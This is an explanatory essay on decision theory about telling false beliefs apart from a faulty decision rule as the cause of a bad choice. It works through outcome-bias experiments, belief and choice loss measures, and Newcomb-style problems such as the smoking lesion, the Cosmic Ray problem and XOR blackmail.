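# False beliefs or a bad decision rule: how to tell which one caused a failure

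## How a choice can go wrong

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Most versions of the theory describe a choice in terms of the agent's world model, values and decision rule. The *world model* is everything the agent believes about how things are and how they depend on one another, including how confident it is in each belief. A degree of confidence expressed as a probability is a *credence*, so a person who thinks rain has a 30% chance has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The agent's values determine how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The *decision rule* is a procedure for choosing an act based on those beliefs and values.

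The best-known decision rule is to pick the act with the highest *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an agent's utility equals the amount of money it receives, a ticket that pays 50 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 20.

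When a choice turns out badly, the fault may lie in any of these ingredients, or the agent may not be at fault. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Better information will help someone who had the facts wrong, but not someone who had them right and reasoned badly. The cause can be hard to identify because an onlooker usually sees only the act and its result, and different faults can lead to the same act.

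### Five sources of a bad outcome

The simplest way a choice can go wrong is bad luck. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes what an agent ought to do in light of all the facts from what it ought to do in light of its beliefs, and illustrates this with a mine rescue. Miners are stuck in one of two shafts, water is rising, and the rescuers can block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft would save all the miners and blocking the wrong one would drown them all, but the rescuers don't know which is which. Given what they know, the best choice is arguably to block neither shaft and accept a smaller loss. Learning afterwards which shaft they should have blocked does not make that decision a bad one.

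False beliefs differ from the rescuers' uncertainty, which fitted their evidence. Here, an agent has false beliefs when its picture of the situation or its credences don't match reality. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an extreme case, in which an agent believes she is playing checkers when the game is chess. She will presumably lose, but her loss would reveal little about her skill at making decisions. A false belief can still be reasonable. Someone who follows a doctored map into a swamp may have reasoned well from the available evidence.

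An agent can also have accurate beliefs but use them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort if he will pass and wasted effort if he will fail, so he shouldn't study. If the student knows that studying raises the chance of passing, the fault lies in his decision rule, which leaves that knowledge out. With one textbook's numbers, the student has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and he values the outcomes at 1 (study and pass), −8 (study and fail), 5 (pass without studying) and −2 (fail without studying). Studying then has the higher expected utility, at 0.1 compared with −0.6 for not studying.

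A choice can also go wrong because the person's values are mistaken. A manager who cares only about short waiting lists, and shortens them by turning patients away, may have had no false beliefs and chosen an efficient way to achieve that goal. Calling the manager's values mistaken requires a standard, such as other people's interests or what the manager would value on reflection. People are more likely to disagree about that standard than about the chance of a flood.

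Finally, the agent may decide well and then do something else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* recounts the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopper who fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and lists what goes in. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective has a false belief and should correct the list. If the mismatch is with the shopper's list, the mistake lies in what the shopper did, and rewriting the list would not fix it.

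Psychologists who study perception already sort errors along these lines. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, divide a perceptual judgment into a likelihood function (how probable the current sensation is, given each possible stimulus), a prior (how probable each stimulus was to begin with), a cost function and a decision rule. The likelihood and the prior belong with beliefs, and the cost function with values. Their review also shows how hard the sorting can be. An observer who reports leftward motion too often may be falling back on a habitual answer when unsure, which is a fault in the rule. But leftward and rightward motion may instead produce internal responses with different amounts of spread, in which case even a perfect rule would look biased to an experimenter. When people must report whether a faint signal is present, some may hold back because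 a false report feels like lying, which is a matter of values. The models in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (2014) add occasional lapses, a form of faulty execution. Each model combines one of three decision rules with the presence or absence of sensory noise, a noisy estimate of the prior, and lapses, which gives 24 candidate accounts of one person's poor performance.

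### Judging decisions by their results

People find it surprisingly hard to set luck aside when they judge a decision, even when they know the odds, which should make luck the easiest of the five sources to rule out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this in five experiments. In the first, 20 students read short medical cases and rated the quality of thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead with it.

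The students read this case twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once with a successful operation and once with the patient's death. On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. If we count only years of life, the operation looks sensible, because a 92% chance of 15 more years averages 13.8 years, compared with 10 without surgery.

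Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in evaluating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed outcome bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. For this reason, it makes sense to open an inquiry after a space-shuttle accident and not after a routine flight. A sceptic could defend the students on the same grounds, because real physicians know more than a questionnaire includes, and a death might be evidence that the physician overlooked a warning sign. A decision-maker can also learn from outcomes about the odds in later cases of the same kind. But neither point applies if the judge already has all the relevant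 information.

To make that condition hold as firmly as possible, Baron and Hershey used simple gambles. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel settled every outcome and that the chooser knew no more than they did. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, people gave choosing the gamble an average rating of 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. The gamble's outcome also affected their ratings when the man turned it down. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

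In another of the experiments, the better decision came with the worse result. Members of a university class imagined that another student was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and the "mystery deck" had an unknown mix. In the two versions relevant here, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card but hard to defend after a red one, because a red card is some evidence that the mystery deck is mostly red. The student who lost and then switched was therefore the better decision-maker. Of the 29 class members who read that the student won both draws, 13 became more willing to let this student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost both, 3 became more willing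 and 12 became less willing.

The original medical experiment had only twenty students, but its result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. The gap persisted (1.71 against 0.96) among participants who said that outcomes should not count, but there were only 44 of them. Asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the full sample averaged more than 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Most participants were therefore applying a standard they openly held, unlike the students, who failed to live up to their own. Neither study included a version with no outcome, so they cannot show whether success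 raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

### Separating belief from choice

The result of a single decision is a poor guide to its quality, at least when the odds are known. We can instead compare acts by their average results. Suppose a year of flood insurance costs 10 and covers the whole loss, a flood costs an uninsured household 100, and the true chance of a flood is 0.2. Suppose also that every household values money in proportion to the amount. Insuring costs 10 for certain, while declining costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, so a household that declines is worse off by 10 in expectation. Yet in four years out of five, it ends the year 10 ahead of its insured neighbours.

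Ana and Ben each face a possible flood that would cost them 100, and insurance against it costs 10. Ana's credence in a flood is 0.05, so she calculates that going uninsured costs 5 on average, and she declines the insurance. Ben's credence is 0.2, which is correct, but he also declines because he never buys insurance. Both are worse off by 10 in expectation, and in any given year the same thing happens to both of them. Comparing their bank balances therefore can't reveal that Ana has a false belief and Ben has a bad decision rule.

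We can distinguish the two causes by telling both Ana and Ben the true chance of a flood. If Ana believes it and keeps the same decision rule, we would expect her to buy insurance now. Ben already knew the chance, so we would expect him to keep declining.

The test result needs careful interpretation. If Ana doesn't change her mind, perhaps she did not trust the figure. Ben's behaviour rules out a false belief about the chance of a flood, but he may have some other false belief, such as that the insurer will refuse to pay. He may also have unusual values. If he plans to knock the house down anyway, so that a flood would cost him only 40, then declining costs him 8 in expectation and is the right choice given his values. Or he may have meant to insure and forgotten to send the form. Correcting one belief tests only that belief, so it can't show which of the remaining explanations is right.

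It is possible to put numbers on the split. Let the *true value* of an act be its expected value calculated with the true chances: −10 for insuring and −20 for declining. Then:

- *Belief loss* is the true value of the best act under accurate beliefs, minus the true value of the act that the agent's own beliefs recommend.
- *Choice loss* is the true value of the act that the agent's own beliefs recommend, minus the true value of the act the agent takes.

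The two add up to the whole expected shortfall because the middle term cancels. A third householder, Cleo, shows why it helps to keep them separate. She shares Ana's credence of 0.05 but always insures, whatever she thinks the odds are.

| | Credence in a flood | Act the beliefs recommend | Act taken | Belief loss | Choice loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.05 | Decline | Decline | 10 | 0 | 10 |
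| Ben | 0.2 | Insure | Decline | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleo | 0.05 | Decline | Insure | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Cleo's two errors cancel, and her record is flawless. She is still in a fragile position. If someone taught her to act on her beliefs and did nothing about the beliefs themselves, she would stop insuring and start losing 10 a year in expectation. (A related measure that Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, apply to language models prices acts by the agent's own estimated beliefs, so that Cleo would show a gap of 5 instead of a gain of 10.)

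Beliefs can be inaccurate even when the belief loss is zero, because a false belief adds to the loss only when it changes which option is recommended. For example, insurance is worth buying whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 0.1. If the true chance is above 0.1 but far below 0.9, someone with a credence of 0.9 is badly wrong about the river but still buys insurance, so the error causes no loss.

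### When the same beliefs recommend different acts

Both definitions use the phrase "the act that the agent's own beliefs recommend", but beliefs and values recommend an act only when combined with a decision rule. The table is based on the assumption that the right rule is to maximise expected utility. A more cautious rule is to choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of insuring is −10 and the worst outcome of declining is −100, so insuring is the better choice under this rule at any credence short of certainty. By that standard, Ana's beliefs recommended insuring all along, so her belief loss falls to 0 and her choice loss rises to 10. Changing the assumed rule therefore shifts the blame from her beliefs to her choice, even though nothing about Ana has changed.

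One could answer that the cautious rule is a bad rule and that expected utility is the proper standard. That would settle the matter if there were only one way to calculate expected utility. There are at least two, and the difference goes back to the student with the exam. To reason properly, the student has to weight passing by the probability of passing *if* she studies, and then by the probability of passing if she doesn't. In general, the expected utility of an act *A* is

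EU(*A*) = Σ P(*S* if *A*) × U(*A* and *S*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *S*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can read the "if" in two ways. Toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also come up heads, although it has no influence on that toss. In the same way, an act can be evidence for something that it does nothing to bring about.

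*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on the agent's performing them. It treats P(*S* if *A*) as the ordinary conditional probability of *S* given *A*, so it counts everything the act is evidence for. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever they cannot affect. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in print in 1978, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. They associated the evidential quantity with an act's value as news and the causal one with how effectively the act gets the agent what it wants. The two quantities agree in most everyday decisions. Studying is evidence of passing because it helps the student pass. Buying flood insurance, in the example above, neither changes the river nor gives the buyer evidence about it.

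The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The agent knows all of this, so a bad choice would come from its decision rule and not from false beliefs.

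A follower of EDT asks what each act would be evidence for. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Given two-boxing, it is 1% likely to be full. The expected utilities, in dollars, are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing. A follower of CDT holds the contents of the box fixed. If *p* is the agent's credence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends it.

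The test that separated Ana from Ben can't be applied here, because neither the EDT follower nor the CDT follower has a false belief about the boxes or the predictor to correct. Both accept the 99% figure and that the contents are settled. They would still disagree about any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time, since with these prizes EDT favours one-boxing above that level and CDT favours two-boxing at every level of accuracy.

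The loss measures also depend on whether EDT or CDT is the standard. If a person understands the problem and takes both boxes, their beliefs recommended one-boxing by EDT's standard, and the choice loss is $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. By CDT's standard it is zero. If the person takes one box, the choice loss is zero by EDT's standard and $1,000 by CDT's. The two theories disagree about the true value of one-boxing, whereas in the flood example everyone could agree on the true value of each act because it followed from the chances.

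The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that each side thinks the other is repeating the student's mistake. One-boxers accuse two-boxers of ignoring the knowledge that their choice is almost certain to match the prediction, while two-boxers accuse one-boxers of weighing states by an act that has no effect on them. The textbook also gives two-boxers an argument that connects with the mine rescue. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well will advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty. The mine rescuers did not know which act was best in light of all the facts, but the agent in Newcomb's problem does, so it seems odd to choose the other act. One-boxers can answer that rationality means pursuing one's goals in light of one's beliefs, and that an agent with these beliefs should expect a million dollars from taking one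 box and a thousand from taking both. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, but attribute this to the options they faced. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than 50 years without reaching a consensus.

Whether the one-boxer and the two-boxer disagree about rules or about beliefs depends on how we classify the imagined situations they use to evaluate acts. James Joyce, a defender of CDT whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, describes rival decision theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". According to Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a third theory, an agent evaluates an act by using its world model to build a *hypothetical*, an imagined version of the situation in which it performs that act. A follower of EDT builds the hypothetical by conditioning on the act, so the contents of the opaque box vary with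 the choice, whereas a follower of CDT changes only the act and whatever it causes, so the contents stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares regard hypotheticals as tools that an agent makes out of its beliefs, which places the disagreement in the rule. Someone who counts hypotheticals as beliefs about what would happen could say that the two agents have different world models, at least one of which is false.

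## Thought experiments where the fault lies in the beliefs

People disagree so stubbornly about Newcomb's problem that it is weak evidence against either theory. Critics of EDT have therefore looked for a similar problem in which nearly everyone would reject EDT's answer, and the most famous is about smoking. But much of what seems wrong with EDT's answer in the smoking problem may come from the beliefs the example gives the agent.

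### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, the public learned that smokers got cancer far more often than non-smokers. Tobacco companies, fearing for their profits, promoted the idea that a genetic disposition caused both cancer and the desire to smoke, so smoking itself did no harm. Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses this story as a possible real-life counterpart of Newcomb's problem.

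The philosopher Brian Skyrms published a fictional case of the same kind in 1980, and Yudkowsky and Soares added numbers to it. In this case, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking doesn't affect anyone's chances. An agent who knows all this, but can't tell whether she has the lesion, must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

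CDT recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't affect the agent's chance of cancer and adds $1,000. To apply EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares treat smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and refraining as a sure sign of its absence, so the agent's credence in cancer is 99% if she smokes and 1% if she doesn't. These are the odds from Newcomb's problem, and they give the same expected payoffs of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. EDT therefore recommends refraining.

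The usual objection is that she gives up a pleasure only to avoid a bad sign, which the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news". Under EDT, it makes no difference whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates it. The tobacco companies, however, assumed that people who believed smoking only indicates cancer would keep smoking.

The description of the problem leaves out how strongly smoking indicates the lesion, but even a very weak link is enough for EDT to recommend refraining. Let *s* be the agent's credence that she has the lesion if she smokes, and *r* her credence that she has it if she refrains. Her credence in cancer is then 0.01 + 0.98*s* or 0.01 + 0.98*r*, and refraining comes out ahead whenever

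980,000 × (*s* − *r*) > 1,000,

which means whenever *s* exceeds *r* by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who wants EDT to recommend smoking has to remove almost the whole link.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a realistic agent would have no such link in her credences. His argument became known as the *tickle defence*, the tickle being a noticeable urge to smoke. Applied to the lesion, it has four steps:

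1. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. The agent can tell whether she has the urge.
3. Once she has taken the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion.
4. Her credence in cancer is therefore the same whether she smokes or refrains, and EDT recommends smoking.

To see how the third step works, suppose that 200 people in a population of 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 180 feel a strong urge to smoke, as do 80 of the other 800. Nine in ten people with the urge smoke, as do one in ten people without it, whether or not they have the lesion.

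| Group | People | Number with the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smokers | 308 | 164 | 53% |
| All non-smokers | 692 | 36 | 5% |
| Urge, smokes | 234 | 162 | 69% |
| Urge, doesn't smoke | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| No urge, smokes | 74 | 2 | 3% |
| No urge, doesn't smoke | 666 | 18 | 3% |

An agent who knew only the first two rows would think smoking was terrible news. With the prizes above, EDT would value refraining at about $939,000 and smoking at about $469,000. But suppose she has noticed that she has the urge. Her credence in the lesion is now 69% whatever she does, so EDT values smoking at about $312,500 and refraining at about $311,500. The urge was bad news, but she already has that news, and refraining won't take it back. Philosophers say that the urge *screens off* smoking from the lesion:

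P(lesion given smoking and urge) = P(lesion given urge).

This works as long as the lesion affects whether someone smokes only through the urge, even if the urge is an imperfect sign of the lesion.

Some common causes may produce no feeling at all, so Eells offered a more general version, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains. A *metatickle* is a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she knows this. If she also knows what her beliefs and desires are, her act can't reveal anything more about the common cause. The same reasoning would make EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. (For Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, the tickle is one instance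 of a broader strategy of holding fixed whatever confounds an act with its apparent result.)

If Eells is right, the agent who refrains has a fault in her beliefs. She applies a figure for smokers in general to herself, although she has more specific evidence. This isn't exactly a false belief, because 53% of smokers in the table really do have the lesion. Refraining costs her $1,000. On the loss measures from the flood example, this is a belief loss by EDT's standard, since her rule would have recommended smoking if she had taken the urge into account, but a choice loss by CDT's standard, since CDT would have recommended smoking even with the beliefs she already had.

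### When nobody smokes

Yudkowsky and Soares object instead that the example requires the agent, whom they call Eve, to believe in a correlation that is false of people who choose as she does. Suppose Eve lives among people who all follow EDT and all believe that smoking indicates the lesion. None of them smokes, so smoking and the lesion aren't correlated in this population. To make her belief accurate, we would have to put her among people who follow some other rule and keep her ignorant of both that difference and her own desires. Although Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, and so had reason to keep a famous counterexample to it, they call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

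The objection shows that something is wrong with the example, but it doesn't show that the decision rule is sound, because correcting the belief doesn't solve the problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, people without it slightly dislike smoking, and nobody knows which kind of person they are, though their acts can still follow their desires. If they all come to believe that smoking is no sign of the lesion, those with the lesion smoke and the others don't. Smoking is then a perfect sign of the lesion, and the corrected belief is false. Believing in the correlation removes it, so among followers of EDT who can't identify their own desires, either belief makes itself false. This instability ends if they know their own desires. People with the lesion then smoke and know why they do, and the correlation in the population adds nothing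 to what each person already knows.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Schwarz reconstructs it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* as follows. Suppose that smoking would be worse news than refraining, and that the agent knows this. Suppose she also knows that if she refrains, this will be her reason. Then refraining reveals only that she follows EDT, which has no bearing on her genes. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the first supposition.

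In response, Schwarz adds details to the case that avoid the contradiction. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent is not a carrier but doesn't know it, and she cares far more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. Because carriers always smoke, refraining would be evidence that she lacks the gene. EDT therefore recommends that she refrain, while CDT recommends that she smoke.

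This version also avoids the objection about false correlations. If everyone followed EDT, the carriers would still smoke and the others would still refrain, so the belief that smokers have the gene would be true. The non-carriers lose out, because they give up a small pleasure to avoid evidence of a gene they don't have. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent. It is odd that someone could fail to notice whether she had an overwhelming desire to smoke, although many psychological theories allow that hidden desires drive what people do. If the case is coherent, it is a better objection to EDT than the original, because it doesn't depend on the agent having a false belief about the population.

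### How much help a rule should need

Defenders of CDT can accept everything Eells says about urges and still ask why the agent has to notice hers. An agent who follows CDT smokes in the original case whatever she knows about her desires, and even if a misleading survey has persuaded her that every smoker has the lesion. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that CDT reaches the right answers without an extra principle or screening procedure. But EDT reaches them only if the agent appropriately "monitors" her deliberation, to use Eells's phrase, quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*.

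One argument for requiring this monitoring is that nobody can apply decision theory without knowing their own credences and utilities. Schwarz calls this confused, because an agent could systematically choose the act with the highest expected utility while knowing nothing about her own beliefs and desires. Ahmed also suggests that the agent would learn of her desire by deliberating, since in deciding to smoke she would become confident that she will. Schwarz replies that this comes too late. Smoking is still bad news until she is certain that she will smoke, and by then she has already decided and EDT can no longer assign a value to refraining.

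The defence also fails if a common cause can affect the act without going through the agent's beliefs and desires. Armendt discusses an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which two prisoners who reason alike must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does. But each may slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and the two prisoners' tendencies to slip are correlated. A slip doesn't come from a prisoner's beliefs and desires, so however well he knows them, his act is still evidence of what the other prisoner does. EDT once again recommends keeping quiet, which Armendt regards as the wrong decision.

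Eells and Sober had already argued, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, that EDT fails in such cases only to the extent that the agent shouldn't regard the situation as one for rational decision. Armendt quotes this argument and answers that deliberating still has a point unless one act is inevitable, and that EDT can go wrong long before then. This seems right, since people with unreliable hands or memories still have reason to think about what to do. Ahmed has a better reply to a version in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. He argues that the agent's real options are to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees. This reply changes what EDT ranks, from completed acts to attempts.

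The causalist's complaint is limited because CDT is still vulnerable to false beliefs about causes, though not to false beliefs about mere correlations. Someone who wrongly thinks that smoking causes cancer in the imaginary world will refrain from smoking under CDT too. EDT and CDT also conflict less often than the lesion problem suggests. In Huttegger's models of deliberation, the agent's changing expectations about her own choice gradually absorb the evidence that her act would provide. He concludes that the two theories then disagree only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices, as in van Fraassen's example.

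### The Cosmic Ray problem

An agent's expectations about her own choice can cause trouble even when there is no lesion. The probability of *S* given *A* is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of *A*, so it is undefined if the agent is certain that she won't do *A*. Suppose Eve can take either $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. EDT then can't evaluate taking the $100, so Eve takes the $1. The standard defence of EDT is that nobody should be so certain, because a stray cosmic ray could strike Eve's brain and make her take the $100.

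Yudkowsky and Soares turn this defence into a new problem. Again, Eve can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she almost always takes the $1, according to her world model. Then if she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly hit her, so under EDT, that act is worth about $100 − $1,000 = −$900. Taking the $1 is worth about $1, so Eve takes the $1.

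Her beliefs are accurate, since she does take the $100 only when a ray hits her, and she then loses $900. But if she had started out expecting to take the $100, that would have been accurate too. Taking the dollar would then have been the sign of a ray, so EDT would have recommended the $100. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and expecting to take the dollar costs her $99.

This makes it hard to say whether Eve's beliefs or her decision rule is at fault. A defender of EDT can point out that Eve's starting belief has to be extreme. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, EDT recommends the dollar only when Eve's credence that she would take the $100 without a ray's interference is below about nine in a million. If she starts out undecided, the $100 looks better, she comes to expect that she will take it, and that expectation keeps it looking better. Huttegger, following Skyrms, describes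 deliberation as a feedback loop of this kind. On this view, Eve's mistake came earlier, when she became almost certain of her choice without a good reason to make it. Ahmed's point about trying may also help the defender. If the ray acts only after she has chosen, choosing the $100 is no evidence of a ray, and an agent who ranks choices instead of completed acts will choose it.

But once Eve has the belief, better information can't help her, because the belief is true. If we told a follower of CDT that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, she would take the $100 anyway and prove us wrong. The belief therefore does harm only under EDT, which is a good reason to put at least part of the blame on EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce for a related criticism, which they apply to a blackmail problem that the tickle defence doesn't address. The criticism is that EDT can hardly be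 the correct theory of rational choice if its followers do well only after someone else has worked out the best act and convinced them that they will choose it. This criticism is weaker in Eve's case, because almost any open-minded starting point leads her to take the $100.

### False beliefs that fit every observation

Eve's belief is true because of what she does. A belief can also be false and still agree with everything the believer's acts allow her to observe. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates this with an invented tribe, the Aitions, who rise before dawn each day to perform a ritual. They believe that their goddess would not let the sun rise without it. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise has agreed with their belief.

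Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*. The agent's act is the best one given its beliefs, and what it observes after acting doesn't change those beliefs. The tribe assigns probability 1 to a causal model in which the sun rises only if they pray. In the true model, it rises whether or not they pray. Both models predict a sunrise after prayer, so praying can't distinguish them. Skipping the ritual could, because only the tribe's model predicts darkness. But given its certainty, the tribe expects that skipping the ritual would teach it nothing and stop the sunrise.

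A simple calculation shows why the tribe's long record of success is worthless as evidence. Suppose that the tribe had some doubt and started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its model. After each observation, it should multiply the odds by

P(observation given the tribe's model) / P(observation given the true model).

After a day with prayer and a sunrise, this ratio is 1/1, so the odds are still 4 to 1 after 10,000 such mornings. One sunrise without prayer would reduce them to zero. Observations can test a belief only if they could have come out differently were the belief false.

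Some false beliefs do lead to acts that expose them. Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. He expected the bounty to reduce the number of snakes, but people started breeding cobras to collect the money, and many escaped. In the formal version, the governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, and he receives −5. He can't explain that result with his model, so he has to revise it. The tribe may have reasoned no worse than the governor, but it was unlucky because the act it chose based on its false belief could never reveal the error.

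The tribe's false beliefs are entirely responsible for its failure. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 and the ritual subtracts 1. This fits the values Halpern and colleagues give under the tribe's model, which are 9 for praying and 0 for skipping. Skipping would really be worth 10, so the belief loss is 1 and the choice loss is 0. EDT and CDT both recommend praying, because the tribe believes that the ritual *causes* the sunrise.

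The followers of EDT who all refrain from smoking are in a similar position. As long as they refrain, they never see a smoker without the lesion, so nothing they observe contradicts their belief that smoking indicates it. If the tribe skipped a morning, it would discover that its belief had been false all along. Eve's situation in the Cosmic Ray problem is different, because her belief about what she does would be true until she deliberately took the $100.

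Testing doesn't always lead to the truth either. In another example by Halpern and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that each succeed half the time. She wrongly believes that one succeeds three-quarters of the time and the other half the time, but she doesn't know which is which. When she settles on one, it succeeds only half the time, so she concludes that the other is the better one and switches. The same thing happens with that one, so she keeps switching forever. Her beliefs are never right, but she loses nothing, because the options are equally good.

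Halpern and colleagues represent an agent who suspects that her model may be incomplete by adding the probability that an act will produce a result she can't foresee and the value she places on such a discovery. These give her a reason to try acts that look worse under her current model, mainly when the acts that look best have a low expected value. Under the tribe's model, praying brings the sunrise and takes little effort, so even a tribe with some curiosity might never skip the prayer.

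## Thought experiments that stipulate accurate beliefs

The praying tribe would sleep in if it had true beliefs, so its failure isn't evidence against any decision rule. To get such evidence, philosophers often stipulate that an agent's beliefs are accurate. If she also has ordinary values, carries out her decisions and isn't just unlucky, a bad choice must come from her rule. In the flood example's terms, the stipulation sets her belief loss to zero.

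Yudkowsky and Soares apply this method to three imaginary agents who have accurate models of the problems they face. Eve again follows EDT, Carl follows CDT, and Fiona follows *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

The method works only if the beliefs stay accurate when the agent acts on them, which they don't in the smoking lesion problem. Critics and defenders of the rule must also be able to agree that the rule's choice is bad. Otherwise, the example only restates their disagreement, as Newcomb's problem does.

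### XOR Blackmail

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published this problem in 2015. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but famously honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two.) The letter explains this arrangement. In this simplified version, the predictor never makes a mistake.

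| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

When Eve receives the letter, she considers what each response would be evidence for. Paying would be conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so she values it at −$1,000. Refusing would be conclusive evidence that there are termites, so she values it at −$1,000,000 and decides to pay.

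Eve's beliefs are accurate, because everyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house. But paying has no effect on whether a house has termites. If one house in ten has them, people who would refuse to pay lose $100,000 on average, while people who would pay lose $100,900. The predictor can keep taking money from people like Eve by finding those with sound houses and sending them good news.

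The tickle defence can't help Eve. It relied on an urge that screens off smoking from the lesion. Here, the termites and Eve's response have nothing to do with each other until the letter arrives, and the letter itself creates the link. Let *T* be any fact about her desires that leaves both responses possible. Then

P(termites given letter, payment and *T*) = 0, and

P(termites given letter, refusal and *T*) = 1.

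Knowing what she is going to do doesn't help either. Suppose that before the letter came, Eve had a credence of 0.1 in termites and was 99% sure that she would pay. Her credence in termites after reading it is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.001.

She is now almost certain that her house is sound. She pays anyway, because refusing would be a sure sign that it isn't.

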